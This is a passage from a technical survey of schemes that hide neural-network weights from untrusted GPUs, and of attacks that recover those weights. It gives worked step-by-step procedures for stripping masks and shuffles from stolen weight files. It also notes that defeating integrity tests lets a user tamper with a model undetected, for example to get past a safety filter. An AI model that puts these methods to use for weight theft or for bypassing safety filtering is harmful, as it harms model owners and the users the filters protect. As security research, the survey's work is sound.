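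| Model | Whole model in the TEE | ArrowCloak | Same split without disguised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 778 ms | 324 ms | 227 ms |
| GPT2-Base | 1,779 ms | 725 ms | 485 ms |
| GPT2-XL | 23,290 ms | 6,394 ms | 4,341 ms |

The last column shows Slalom, an earlier system that hides the user's input, but not the weights, from the GPU. On average, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as the TEE alone and took 46% longer than Slalom. Its speedup over the TEE alone grew with model size. Recovering the true outputs took 41% of ArrowCloak's running time, and the GPU's multiplications took 16%.

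### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors, a well-known problem in cryptography. In this problem, an attacker has to find secret whole numbers from many linear equations. Each answer has a small random error added, and the attacker sees only its remainder after division by a fixed number. Ordinary algebra could solve the equations if they had no errors, but the errors seem to make the problem so hard that cryptographers base encryption schemes on it.

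The link to ArrowCloak comes from the way the owner builds v. Since v is a sum of private columns, every exposed column is a mixture of them, and the obfuscated weights equal the private weights multiplied by a secret matrix. If S is the inverse of that matrix, then

W_pre = W_obf S + (W_pre − W),

where W_pre is the public parent's weight matrix. The thief knows W_pre and W_obf. Wang and colleagues treated S as the secret of a Learning with Errors problem and the changes made by fine-tuning, W_pre − W, as its random errors. They checked that these changes roughly follow a bell curve and that their spread, after rounding to whole numbers, exceeds a threshold of about 55.

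Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, a paper from August 2026, found three faults in this argument.

To establish that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors is to solve, Wang and colleagues would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They showed only that ArrowCloak's equation can take the same form, and an easy problem can have the same form as a hard one. For example, finding the shortest route through thousands of cities is very difficult, but anyone can do it for three.

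Learning with Errors uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied each matrix by the same large factor and rounded the results. This breaks the equation, because W_obf S is a product of two matrices and picks up the factor twice, while the other terms pick it up once. For example, multiplying each number in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5 by 4 gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 on the left and 2 on the right. Taking remainders does not generally repair this mismatch. The original equation involves no remainders, and Liu and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, ordinary least-squares fitting can efficiently solve the version of Learning with Errors that has no remainders.

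The numbers also lack the randomness that makes the standard problem hard. In that problem, the known coefficients are completely random and the errors are independent of them. In ArrowCloak, both come from the same private weights, and the secret S has a simple structure. Checking that the errors follow a bell curve does not address this, and often they do not follow one. The fine-tuning changes passed the same kind of test in all 73 protected layers of a BERT-Base model, but in only 1 of 48 layers of an image classifier and in none of the 128 layers of either of two image generators. Their spread passed its test everywhere, but that test is weak because a larger rounding factor always makes it easier to pass.

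MOSAIC, a preprint from July 2026, had separately criticised the same argument without breaking the scheme. A scheme with a faulty proof may still be secure, so Liu and colleagues then attacked the disguise itself.

### A worked example with three columns

The weakness is that every column contains a multiple of the same vector. Take three private columns with four weights each:

a = (1, 2, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 3, 0), c = (2, 0, 0, 1).

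Let v be their sum, (3, 3, 3, 1). The owner scales the columns by 2, 3 and 1 and adds 5v to each, so the GPU holds

2a + 5v = (17, 19, 15, 5)

3b + 5v = (15, 18, 24, 5)

c + 5v = (17, 15, 15, 6).

To keep the example simple, suppose that fine-tuning changed nothing, so that a, b and c are also the columns of the public parent, and leave the exposed columns in their original order. ArrowMatch compares each exposed column with the three public ones and gets these cosine similarities:

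| Exposed column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 5v | 0.820 | 0.675 | 0.581 |
| 3b + 5v | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.462 |
| c + 5v | 0.755 | 0.682 | 0.643 |

The third exposed column comes from c, but ArrowMatch pairs it with a, because its similarity to a (0.755) is higher than its similarity to c (0.643). With only three columns, a thief might notice that a now has two partners and c has none, and correct the mistake by elimination, but this doesn't work when hundreds of columns all lean towards v.

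Now suppose the thief knows v. Any column x splits into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. Projecting v out means keeping only the part at right angles:

x − (x·v / v·v) v.

Here v·v = 28. For the third exposed column, x·v = 147, and 147 / 28 = 5.25. Subtracting 5.25v from (17, 15, 15, 6) leaves (1.25, −0.75, −0.75, 0.75). For the public column c, x·v = 7, and subtracting 0.25v from (2, 0, 0, 1) leaves the same vector. Removing the v component in the same way makes the first exposed column exactly twice the projected a, and the second exactly three times the projected b. Every correct pair now has a cosine similarity of 1, and every wrong pair has a negative similarity.

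The projection turns any multiple of v into zero, so the thief doesn't need to know the secret multiples. To recover the private column, the thief finds numbers p and s for which pc + sv equals the third exposed column. The second entry gives 3s = 15, so s = 5, and the first gives 2p + 15 = 17, so p = 1. Subtracting 5v from the exposed column and dividing by 1 gives c.

The example hands v to the thief, whereas the real attack has to estimate it from the obfuscated weights.

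### ArrowRevelio: estimating the shared vector

The attack by Liu and colleagues, called ArrowRevelio, takes only the obfuscated weights and the public parent model. It sends no queries to the working model and uses no labelled data. For each weight matrix, the program takes these steps:

1. Subtract the average exposed column from every exposed column. Then use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions in which a matrix's columns vary most, and take the strongest direction as the estimate of v's direction.
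2. Project that direction out of the exposed columns and the public ones.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every exposed column with every public one, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
4. For each pair, find the multiple of the public column and the multiple of the estimated direction that together come closest to the exposed column. Subtract the second multiple from the exposed column and divide by the scale.

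The estimate in step 1 works because v is much longer than the weight columns it hides. In ArrowCloak's released code, each kᵢ is a whole number from 0 to 4, so in a layer with 768 columns, v is the sum of several hundred columns, each multiplied by its kᵢ. If the columns neither line up nor cancel, v is about 68 times as long as a typical column. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of v to every column, so the exposed columns differ from one another mainly along v. Using the same multiple for every column would not protect the weights either, because subtracting the average column would then remove the mask completely. The worked example uses such a constant multiple, 5, for all three columns.

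Liu and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the estimated and the true direction satisfies

sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ,

where λ is the strength of the mask in the exposed matrix and δ is the strength of everything else. In three models, δ/λ was below 0.0006 in every layer, which guarantees an error of no more than about 2 degrees. The actual error was at most 0.032 degrees. Under the conditions of their proof, δ/λ also shrinks as layers get wider, so a larger model should be easier to attack.

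The owner could add smaller multiples of v, but the exposed columns would then point closer to their original directions, which is what ArrowMatch needs. Liu and colleagues did not look for an intermediate size that would stop both attacks.

### How closely the copies match

They tested ArrowRevelio on six models, using the numbers that ArrowCloak's released code generates. It put between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in the right place. For the four models with a measurable task, the results were:

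| Model and task | Columns matched | Victim model's score | Copy's score | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images (Kvasir-SEG) | 99.92% | 89.61 | 87.58 | 98.35% |

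The scores for the first three are accuracies, and the last is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted outline and the correct one. Agreement between a copy and its victim measures theft more directly than accuracy does, because it also counts the mistakes they share. The three copied classifiers agreed with their victims on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs and were within 1.6 percentage points of the victims' accuracy, although the thief had done no fine-tuning.

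The other two models were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 with adapters for jewellery and emoji. All their columns matched, but the pictures were not identical. Given the same prompts and random seeds, the copy of the emoji model drew the same main subject with different accessories and backgrounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the weights build up over the many steps such a model takes to refine a picture.

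On BERT-Base, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds on a workstation. It needs only one set of obfuscated weights, so ArrowCloak's periodic change of secret does not help once a thief has copied a single version from the GPU's memory. An intruder who copies that memory once and never sees the model run can rebuild the model just as a device's user can, so disguised weights lose an advantage over an ordinary weight file.

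The attack depends on having the exact public parent. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-2's true parent with a separately trained model of the same architecture, only 0.09% of the columns matched, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about chance on a two-way task. An owner who trains a model from scratch and keeps every earlier version private is therefore safe from this attack.

Hiding which public model was the parent gives little protection, though, because a thief can try every public model with the right layer sizes. For each one, the thief can measure how much better each column's best match is than its second best. This gap averaged 0.80 for the true parent and 0.01 for the other model.

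### Adding more shared vectors

If one shared vector is too easy to find, the owner could use several and add a different combination of them to each column. The number of independent vectors is the rank of the mask. Zhou, Li and colleagues, who broke ArrowCloak with a different method in September 2026, write the original scheme as (W + L)DΠ, where L is a low-rank mask.

Liu and colleagues extended ArrowCloak to higher ranks and attacked it again on BERT-Base with the sentiment task. The program did not need to know the rank. It looked for the sharpest drop in the strengths that singular value decomposition reports, and found the true rank in every layer at every setting. The TEE's extra work, however, grows in proportion to the rank:

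| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Agreement with the victim model | Work to remove the mask, compared with running the matrix multiplications in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original ArrowCloak) | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 512, the thief can still find the secret order of the columns, because 256 of the 768 dimensions lie outside the mask and are enough to tell the columns apart. But the thief cannot separate the mask from the private weights inside the space the mask occupies, so the fit in step 4 fills that space with the public parent's values. At rank 1, the copy misses what fine-tuning changed along one of the 768 dimensions. At rank 512, it misses the changes along two thirds of them and agrees with the victim no more often than a coin toss would.

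By then the disguise no longer helps, because removing the mask takes as much arithmetic as running the protected matrix multiplications inside the TEE. These are operation counts, not measured times, so the break-even point on a real device could differ. The 48.05% is also the result for a thief who does no fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred labelled examples would repair the partly recovered copies, so even at the higher ranks the owner may get less protection than the table suggests.

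## Collapse: one attack on NNSplitter and four later schemes

ArrowMatch undoes shuffling and rescaling, and ArrowRevelio removes ArrowCloak's shared vector. Neither attack targets the few hundred altered weights that NNSplitter scatters through a network. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University published an attack called Collapse that works against all of these schemes. They showed that the schemes are special cases of one formula and designed the attack against that formula.

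### One formula

In the formula, the GPU holds

W_obf = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where W is the private weight matrix, S is a sparse mask (zero except at a few positions), L is a low-rank mask, and D and Π rescale and shuffle the columns. Most schemes use only some of these parts:

| Scheme | What it does to the weights | Case of the formula | Does the secret change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Alters a few hundred of them | W + S | No |
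| LoRO | Adds a mask that covers every weight | W + L | Yes |
| TSQP | Trains them to differ from the parent, then rescales them | WD | No |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles the columns | WΠ | No |
| ArrowCloak | Adds multiples of one vector, then rescales and shuffles | (W + L)DΠ | Yes |

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a thief with statistical knowledge of the original weights could get past earlier disguises, and concluded that a mask should cover every weight. Its mask is the product of two thin matrices, A and Bᵀ. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs and a mask of rank 2, the TEE multiplies each token by A and then by Bᵀ, which takes 3,072 multiplications instead of the layer's 589,824. LoRO also builds the masks for all layers from a few stored factors, which cuts the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. The paper reports 1.49 times the normal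 running time, compared with 112 times for a model that runs wholly in the TEE. It puts the thief's accuracy at 0.94 times a baseline, presumably the black-box reference, compared with 3.37 times or more against earlier schemes.

Any combination of these tricks reduces to the same formula. Swapping two columns and then multiplying them by 2 and 5 gives the same matrix as multiplying them by 5 and 2 and then swapping. Two shuffles in a row equal one shuffle, and two low-rank masks add up to one mask of somewhat higher rank. An attack on the full formula therefore works on every combination, as long as the masks stay sparse and low-rank enough for the TEE to remove them with little computation.

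The formula covers only changes to the weights, so it leaves out protections such as the one-time pads that hide a layer's inputs. It also leaves out GroupCover, which mixes whole groups of columns together. Zhou, Li and colleagues did not attack GroupCover, but they point out that it groups columns by their distance from one another instead of at random. The public parent's columns lie at similar distances, so a thief could probably guess the groups.

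### What each part leaves readable

Shuffling and rescaling leave the direction of every column intact, which is all that ArrowMatch needs.

A sparse mask leaves nearly every weight unchanged, so it does not change the columns' directions much either. Suppose a column has 768 weights, each 1 or −1, and the owner changes one of them from 1 to 20. The cosine similarity between the old and new columns is still 0.83, whereas unrelated columns have similarities near zero.

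A low-rank mask changes every weight, but a rank-2 mask changes each 768-dimensional column only within a two-dimensional subspace. A thief can compare the other 766 dimensions with those of the public parent model, as ArrowRevelio does.

### Lining up several disguised copies

The thief in this attack is the device's user, who can copy the obfuscated weights from the GPU's memory whenever the TEE changes its secret. LoRO and ArrowCloak change their secrets to stop a thief from collecting many observations under any one secret. Collapse exploits these changes, because each one gives the thief another obfuscated copy of the same weights.

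In the first stage, the program matches the columns of one copy to those of another by counting independent directions. If k columns from each of two copies come from the same k private columns, together they span k + 2r directions, where r is the rank of each copy's mask. The private columns contribute k directions and each mask contributes r. Each column in the first set that has no partner in the second adds one more. For sets of 32 columns and masks of rank 2, the count is 36 if the sets match completely and 37 if they differ in one column. The count can't exceed 64, the total number of columns, so the test is informative only when the sets share at least four.

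The program starts with two random sets of columns and swaps columns in one of them, keeping the swaps that lower the count, until the sets match. It then removes one column from each set. If the remaining columns still match, the two it removed are partners. After pairing the whole set, it adds the layer's other columns one at a time and pairs them the same way. In BERT-Base, two random sets of 80 columns overlap enough to start about 94% of the time. If they don't, the program draws new sets.

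The second stage removes the low-rank mask and needs four aligned copies, which the program splits into two pairs. Within a pair, it picks two blocks of columns that have no private column in common. Any direction that both blocks share must come from the masks, so this step identifies the mask directions in that pair. The other pair has different masks and supplies the missing information. For each column, the program solves a linear system, with 768 equations in nine unknowns if the mask has rank 2. The result is (W + S)D, the private weights with the sparse mask and the scaling still in place.

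ArrowRevelio needs only one copy but loses whatever fine-tuning changed along the masked directions, which Collapse recovers. Collapse requires the mask's rank to be at most a quarter of the column length, so on BERT-Base the published method should fail above rank 192. By the operation counts of Liu and colleagues, removing a mask of that rank takes 37.5% as much arithmetic as running the protected matrix multiplications in the TEE, so avoiding the attack this way would require a lot of extra computation from the owner.

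### NNSplitter needs only the last stage

In the third stage, the program pairs each column of the result with the most similar column in the public parent, as ArrowMatch does, and estimates its scale. It then looks for individual weights that differ from the parent by much more than their neighbours do, and replaces them with the parent's values. Finally, the thief fine-tunes the rebuilt model on labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data.

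NNSplitter does not shuffle, rescale or add a low-rank mask, and its sparse mask never changes, so the attack's first two stages are unnecessary. The thief needs one copy of the file and does not need to observe the network running.

Suppose a column of the public parent is (0.30, −0.001, 0.12, −0.25). Fine-tuning turns it into (0.31, −0.0011, 0.11, −0.26), and NNSplitter changes the second weight to 0.90. The program multiplies the public column by about 1.02, the factor that brings it closest to the exposed column. The two columns then differ by about 0.004, 0.901, 0.012 and 0.005, so the second weight stands out. The thief replaces it with the public value, −0.001, which is within 0.0001 of the private one.

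False alarms do the thief little harm, because the program replaces a wrongly flagged weight with the parent's value, which is nearly the same. The thief can therefore flag many more weights than NNSplitter changed and still keep almost everything the owner's fine-tuning added.

A model owner using NNSplitter would gain nothing by altering a different set of weights from time to time. A thief with three such copies could keep the value that at least two of them share at each position. Each copy would have only a few hundred altered weights among millions, so two copies would almost never differ from the original at the same position, and the thief would recover the original exactly without a public parent. Zhou, Li and colleagues describe a more elaborate version of this idea for schemes that change every part of the secret at once, but give no test results.

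### Ten tests on four models

They tested Collapse on an image classifier (ViT-Base) and three language models, the largest with 1.54 billion weights. The language tasks were the sentence-pair test MNLI, the sentiment test SST-2 and QNLI, in which the model decides whether a passage answers a question. These are the results for NNSplitter's kind of mask:

| Model | Task | Exposed model | After Collapse | Black-box reference | White-box reference |
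|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 1.94% | 90.28% | 68.44% | 90.44% |
| BERT-Base | MNLI | 33.01% | 84.67% | 45.80% | 84.67% |
| BERT-Base | QNLI | 49.80% | 90.43% | 63.48% | 90.43% |
| BERT-Base | SST-2 | 49.02% | 93.16% | 58.20% | 93.16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 34.77% | 83.79% | 66.41% | 84.38% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | QNLI | 50.00% | 89.84% | 62.11% | 91.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 49.02% | 94.34% | 51.17% | 94.14% |
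| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | 34.18% | 89.26% | 72.36% | 91.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | QNLI | 47.07% | 93.16% | 67.58% | 93.75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 47.27% | 96.48% | 69.53% | 96.68% |
| Average | | 39.61% | 90.54% | 62.51% | 91.11% |

The exposed models do no better than guessing, which would average about 40% accuracy over these tasks. Collapse closes 98% of the gap between the two references. On the image task, it raises a classifier's accuracy from 1.94% to 90.28%, almost exactly what a thief with the true weights would get.

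The other schemes did no better. The averages over the same ten tests were:

| Scheme | Exposed model | After Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four parts of the formula together | 39.69% | 89.97% |

Combining every technique in the family lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by about half a percentage point compared with NNSplitter's mask alone. In all sixty tests, the stolen copy came within three points of the white-box reference.

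These results come from single runs. The language accuracies in the NNSplitter test are all multiples of 1/1,024, which suggests that each test used about a thousand examples. Differences of about a point between schemes are therefore probably noise, unlike the jump from 40% to 90%.

The black-box reference is less reliable. One per cent of SST-2 is about 670 labelled sentences, and a thief who carefully fine-tuned BERT-Base on them would probably beat 58.20%.

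To check that the attack's success did not come from fine-tuning alone, Zhou, Li and colleagues measured each stage on BERT-Base with all four parts of the formula in place. The program aligned all the columns across copies, recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity and put every column in its true order. It found 99.22% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed, and 99.36% of the weights it flagged had in fact been changed.

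### How far the NNSplitter result reaches

The test reproduced the form of NNSplitter's disguise, a fixed sparse mask, but not the whole procedure, in which a controller picks the filters and an optimiser picks the changes. NNSplitter used convolutional image classifiers, whereas Collapse has results only for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Neither difference is likely to protect NNSplitter, because its large changes to near-zero weights would still stand out in a comparison with a public parent model. Smaller changes would be harder to find but would also do less damage. Concentrating the changes in a few filters could hide some of them by raising the typical difference in those filters. But NNSplitter made only 275 changes in a ResNet-18, or about 14 per layer, and a single filter can have thousands of weights.

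The study also reports a running time for the correction, which the NNSplitter paper omits. On one 768 × 768 layer of BERT-Base with 768 tokens, the GPU took 0.24 milliseconds to multiply the matrices and the TEE took 7.4 milliseconds to remove a sparse mask. The TEE ran Python code, so a tuned version should be much faster.

### A thief without a public parent

Collapse's third stage depends on a public parent, which an owner can deny the thief by training a model from scratch.

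How much this helps depends on the scheme. LoRO neither shuffles nor rescales, so the second stage alone should recover its private weights without using the parent. This follows from the formula, though nobody has reported testing it. For ArrowCloak, the same stage would recover each private column except for its length and position, which the thief would still need a way to find.

A thief can search the stolen file for the weights that NNSplitter altered. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) repeats a finding, which it credits to GroupCover, that a trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and altered weights show up as clusters on it. The thief can then retrain only those weights. NNSplitter seems particularly vulnerable to this because it caps every change at the same two limits, and an optimiser that tries to maximise damage will tend to push many weights to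 those limits.

A thief without the parent loses the most accurate way of finding the changes, but the file still contains more than 99.99% of the private weights. Keeping the parent private therefore makes the theft harder, but it doesn't bring NNSplitter close to the black-box reference.

### Noise prepared in advance

Saini and colleagues' attack on reused pads can also break TransLinkGuard, and it needs neither a public parent nor labelled data. TransLinkGuard shuffles each layer's weights in a different order, so the TEE sometimes has to rearrange the values passing through the network to suit the next matrix. A user who saw the same values before and after this rearrangement could easily work out the secret order, so the TEE adds a one-time pad before it shuffles them.

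The attack works if the TEE mixes its pads from a small stored set. Suppose it stores ten and the user runs the same prompt eleven times. The eleven messages to the GPU differ only in their noise, and the ten differences between them normally cover every direction the noise can take. The user can then look for combinations of entries in which the noise always cancels. These combinations depend only on the secret order and the true values, which the user has already seen, so with enough tokens the user can recover the order.

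Saini and colleagues found that their attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. It recovers the private weights themselves, whereas Collapse has to fill gaps from a parent model and then fine-tune. An owner who trained a model from scratch would therefore be as exposed to their attack as any other owner.

SOTER and TSQP also reuse stored material when they check the GPU's answers for tampering. The TEE adds test inputs with known answers to each batch. It makes them by mixing ten stored inputs, so all the tests lie in the same ten-dimensional space. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify that space by comparing batches, then answer the tests correctly and alter everything else. This lets a user change the model's behaviour without detection, for instance to get past a safety filter. A thief who only wants the weights doesn't need to do this, since Collapse works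 without any tampering.

### Replies that mix the columns

Collapse relies on each exposed column coming from a single private column. Zhou, Li and colleagues propose an extended scheme that breaks this link by mixing columns in pairs. Suppose the private columns are a and b, and the GPU holds a + 3b and 2a + 7b. If the GPU returns y₁ and y₂, the TEE computes the true output for a as 7y₁ − 3y₂ and for b as y₂ − 2y₁.

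Mixing pairs of columns alone would probably not be enough. If a and b are equally long and at right angles, a + 3b has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with b and 0.32 with a, so a thief who looked for two matching columns instead of one could find both. The extended scheme therefore also mixes the rows in pairs and adjusts the layer's input to match. This scrambles the entries within each column, so comparing the columns directly with those of the public parent no longer works.

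Against this scheme, Collapse averaged 62.23% over nine of the ten tests, compared with a black-box reference of 62.40% for the same nine. The average hides some leakage. On the sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the thief reached 66.94%, well above the black-box 51.17%. On ViT-Base, the thief got 53.40%, well below the black-box 68.44%, and would have discarded the stolen weights. A thief who kept the better result in each test would average about 65.6%.

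That is still a large improvement on 90%, but Zhou, Li and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new mixing. They acknowledge this, claim no general security and leave adapted attacks to later work. ArrowCloak had similar evidence in August 2025, when it kept an unadapted ArrowMatch close to the black-box reference, but it was broken a year later.

The extended scheme is about as fast as ArrowCloak. Its prototype took 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT-Base, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Disguising the data took twice as long as in ArrowCloak, but transfers and recovering the outputs took most of the time in both schemes.

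*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also mixes columns but aims to save time by sending less data back to the TEE. Each layer's disguised output passes straight into the next disguised layer, so data need not return to the TEE after every layer. SLIM mixes small groups of columns with Householder matrices. Applying one of these matrices twice restores the original columns, so the TEE can undo the mixing with little computation. SLIM then shuffles the columns and mixes them again, so that each exposed column combines many private ones. Wang, Guan and colleagues report speeds up to 13.80 times those of earlier disguises, along with robust security.

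Mirrors and shuffles preserve lengths and angles, so no number of them changes a matrix's singular values, the strengths of its main directions. Fine-tuning changes singular values only slightly. Unless SLIM adds something else, a thief could use them to line up an exposed matrix with its public parent. This is only a suggestion for an attack, but an owner would want to see it fail before relying on the scheme.

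Zheng and colleagues' ConvShatter disguises a convolutional network by subtracting a secret mixture of random filters from each private filter, adding decoys and shuffling everything. They report that thieves do no better than guessing. However, the efficient version subtracts the same mixture from every filter in a layer, so the difference between two disguised filters equals the difference between the originals. The mixture is therefore a rank-one mask of the weakest kind, and the protection depends mostly on the shuffling. The manuscript also looks unfinished, as its abstract still contains a note to fill in the headline speed figure.

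Chiang and colleagues, whose July 2026 preprint had faulted ArrowCloak's appeal to Learning with Errors, base MOSAIC's masks on that problem and on Learning Parity with Noise, a related problem whose equations involve only zeros and ones. If the connection holds, anyone who could strip the masks could also solve a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades. None of the schemes that fit the common formula can offer this assurance.

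According to a brief summary by the security firm zkSecurity, MOSAIC runs models with 70 billion weights and nearly matches the accuracy of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A reader commented on the summary that one benchmark can miss small arithmetic errors, which might build up over long answers. The objection is reasonable, and tests on long outputs would settle it.

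## Keeping the whole model inside trusted hardware

The disguises that ArrowRevelio and Collapse broke were meant for TEEs too small and too slow to run a whole network. Where the hardware has improved, the owner can encrypt all the weights and let only the TEE decrypt them. The secret is then an ordinary decryption key, and the untrusted side never holds readable weights.

### From encrypted file to running model

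Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, sets out a reference design for servers:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a random key, here called the model key, and stores the file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key server controls access to the model key.
2. A server starts a small loader program in its TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation. It also contains a public key that the loader has just generated.
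3. The key server checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it encrypts the model key with the loader's public key and sends it back, so that only the loader can read it.
4. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE, runs the model and lets out only the answers.

The loader contains no secrets, so the owner can publish its code for inspection. Inspection matters because attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains. A loader that accidentally wrote weights to a log file would still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which lets each party compile the source and check that the result matches the program in use.

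### What a thief of the encrypted file holds

Someone who copies the encrypted file gets data that looks random and reveals little beyond the model's size. The thief can't fine-tune it or compare its columns with a public parent model, so stays at the black-box reference. NNSplitter's kind of mask leaves more than 99.99% of the weights readable, which is why Collapse could bring a masked copy close to the white-box reference.

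Part of a decryption key is almost useless, unlike a partial list of NNSplitter's altered weights. Someone who learns half of a 256-bit key still has 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try, and every wrong one decrypts the weights to noise.

Encryption doesn't protect readable copies stored elsewhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat the whole arrangement. Attackers could also exploit the key server. Many owners would find it easiest to use the cloud provider's own key service, but then an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and decrypt them without attacking any hardware.

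An owner can avoid this by running a separate key server, which is hard to build securely, or by placing the key service inside the TEE. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights.

### Phones: TZ-LLM

In TZ-LLM, the phone system mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues store the encrypted weights and the model key on the phone. The model key is itself encrypted with a key that the hardware protects. Only the TEE's operating system can decrypt the model key, and it gives the decrypted key only to the program that runs the language model.

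A phone can't permanently reserve enough memory for a large model, so TZ-LLM has to claim it when a prompt arrives. On the test board, clearing 8 gigabytes of contiguous memory for Llama-3-8B took up to 4.2 seconds, reading the weights from storage took 4.1 seconds and decrypting them took 0.9 seconds. TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by overlapping the steps. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can fetch and decrypt later layers while it computes the earlier ones. Afterwards it frees the memory of the last layers first, so the early layers are still in memory for the next prompt.

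TZ-LLM also has to share the phone's neural processor with ordinary apps. The existing driver, the software that controls the processor, has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, and any flaw in them would endanger the TEE if the whole driver ran there. Wang and colleagues moved only the part that launches jobs, about 1,000 lines, into the TEE. Before a protected job starts, this small driver cuts off the ordinary system's access to the processor and waits for any unprotected job to finish.

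Once the model has begun to answer, it produces tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than an unprotected model. The 5.2% to 28.3% slowdown given earlier for the first token is relative to an unprotected system that also loads its weights on demand. Relative to a model kept permanently in ordinary memory, the overhead was 13.0% to 18.9% for 512-token prompts but as much as 8.5 times for shorter ones, where loading takes most of the time. Caching some layers reduces this overhead.

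The phone's ordinary operating system can still see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each job takes, which might reveal the architecture but not the weights. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on unencrypted memory chips. This is a more serious gap because the suspected thief owns the phone.

### Data centres: confidential GPUs

Recent NVIDIA server GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE to the GPU. The main processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the cloud operator can't read, and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection depends on such a machine, which is built on technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. A weakness in the processor can therefore undermine the GPU's protection as well.

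Measurements of the slowdown vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on a rented Google Cloud server. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected speed, which are losses of 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected speed.

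Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested NVIDIA's B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and showed that performance depends heavily on the software.

| Study | GPU | Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Running Mistral-7B | 15.0% lower throughput, first token 21.8% later |
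| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Running Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% lower throughput, first token 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, four or eight | Running a model with 229 billion weights, tuned software | About 1.5% or 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running a model with unmodified software | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, eight | Training | 10–13% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it delays commands and data that cross an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid found that each command that starts work on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. In a synthetic test, producing one token took 181 such commands, and the protected version took 2.41 times as long. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, it took only 1.04 times as long. Combining commands doesn't fix the slowdown when training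 on several GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data with one another.

Given these figures, the main argument for splitting a network no longer holds, at least in data centres that have such GPUs. Confidential GPUs hide every weight and slow the model less than ArrowCloak does, in most of these tests even without careful tuning. An owner whose model runs on phones, older GPUs or other companies' AI chips may not have this option.

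### Attacks on the memory bus

Both the split schemes and whole-model encryption assume that a thief can't break into the TEE. In 2025, three attacks showed that someone with access to a server can do so cheaply.

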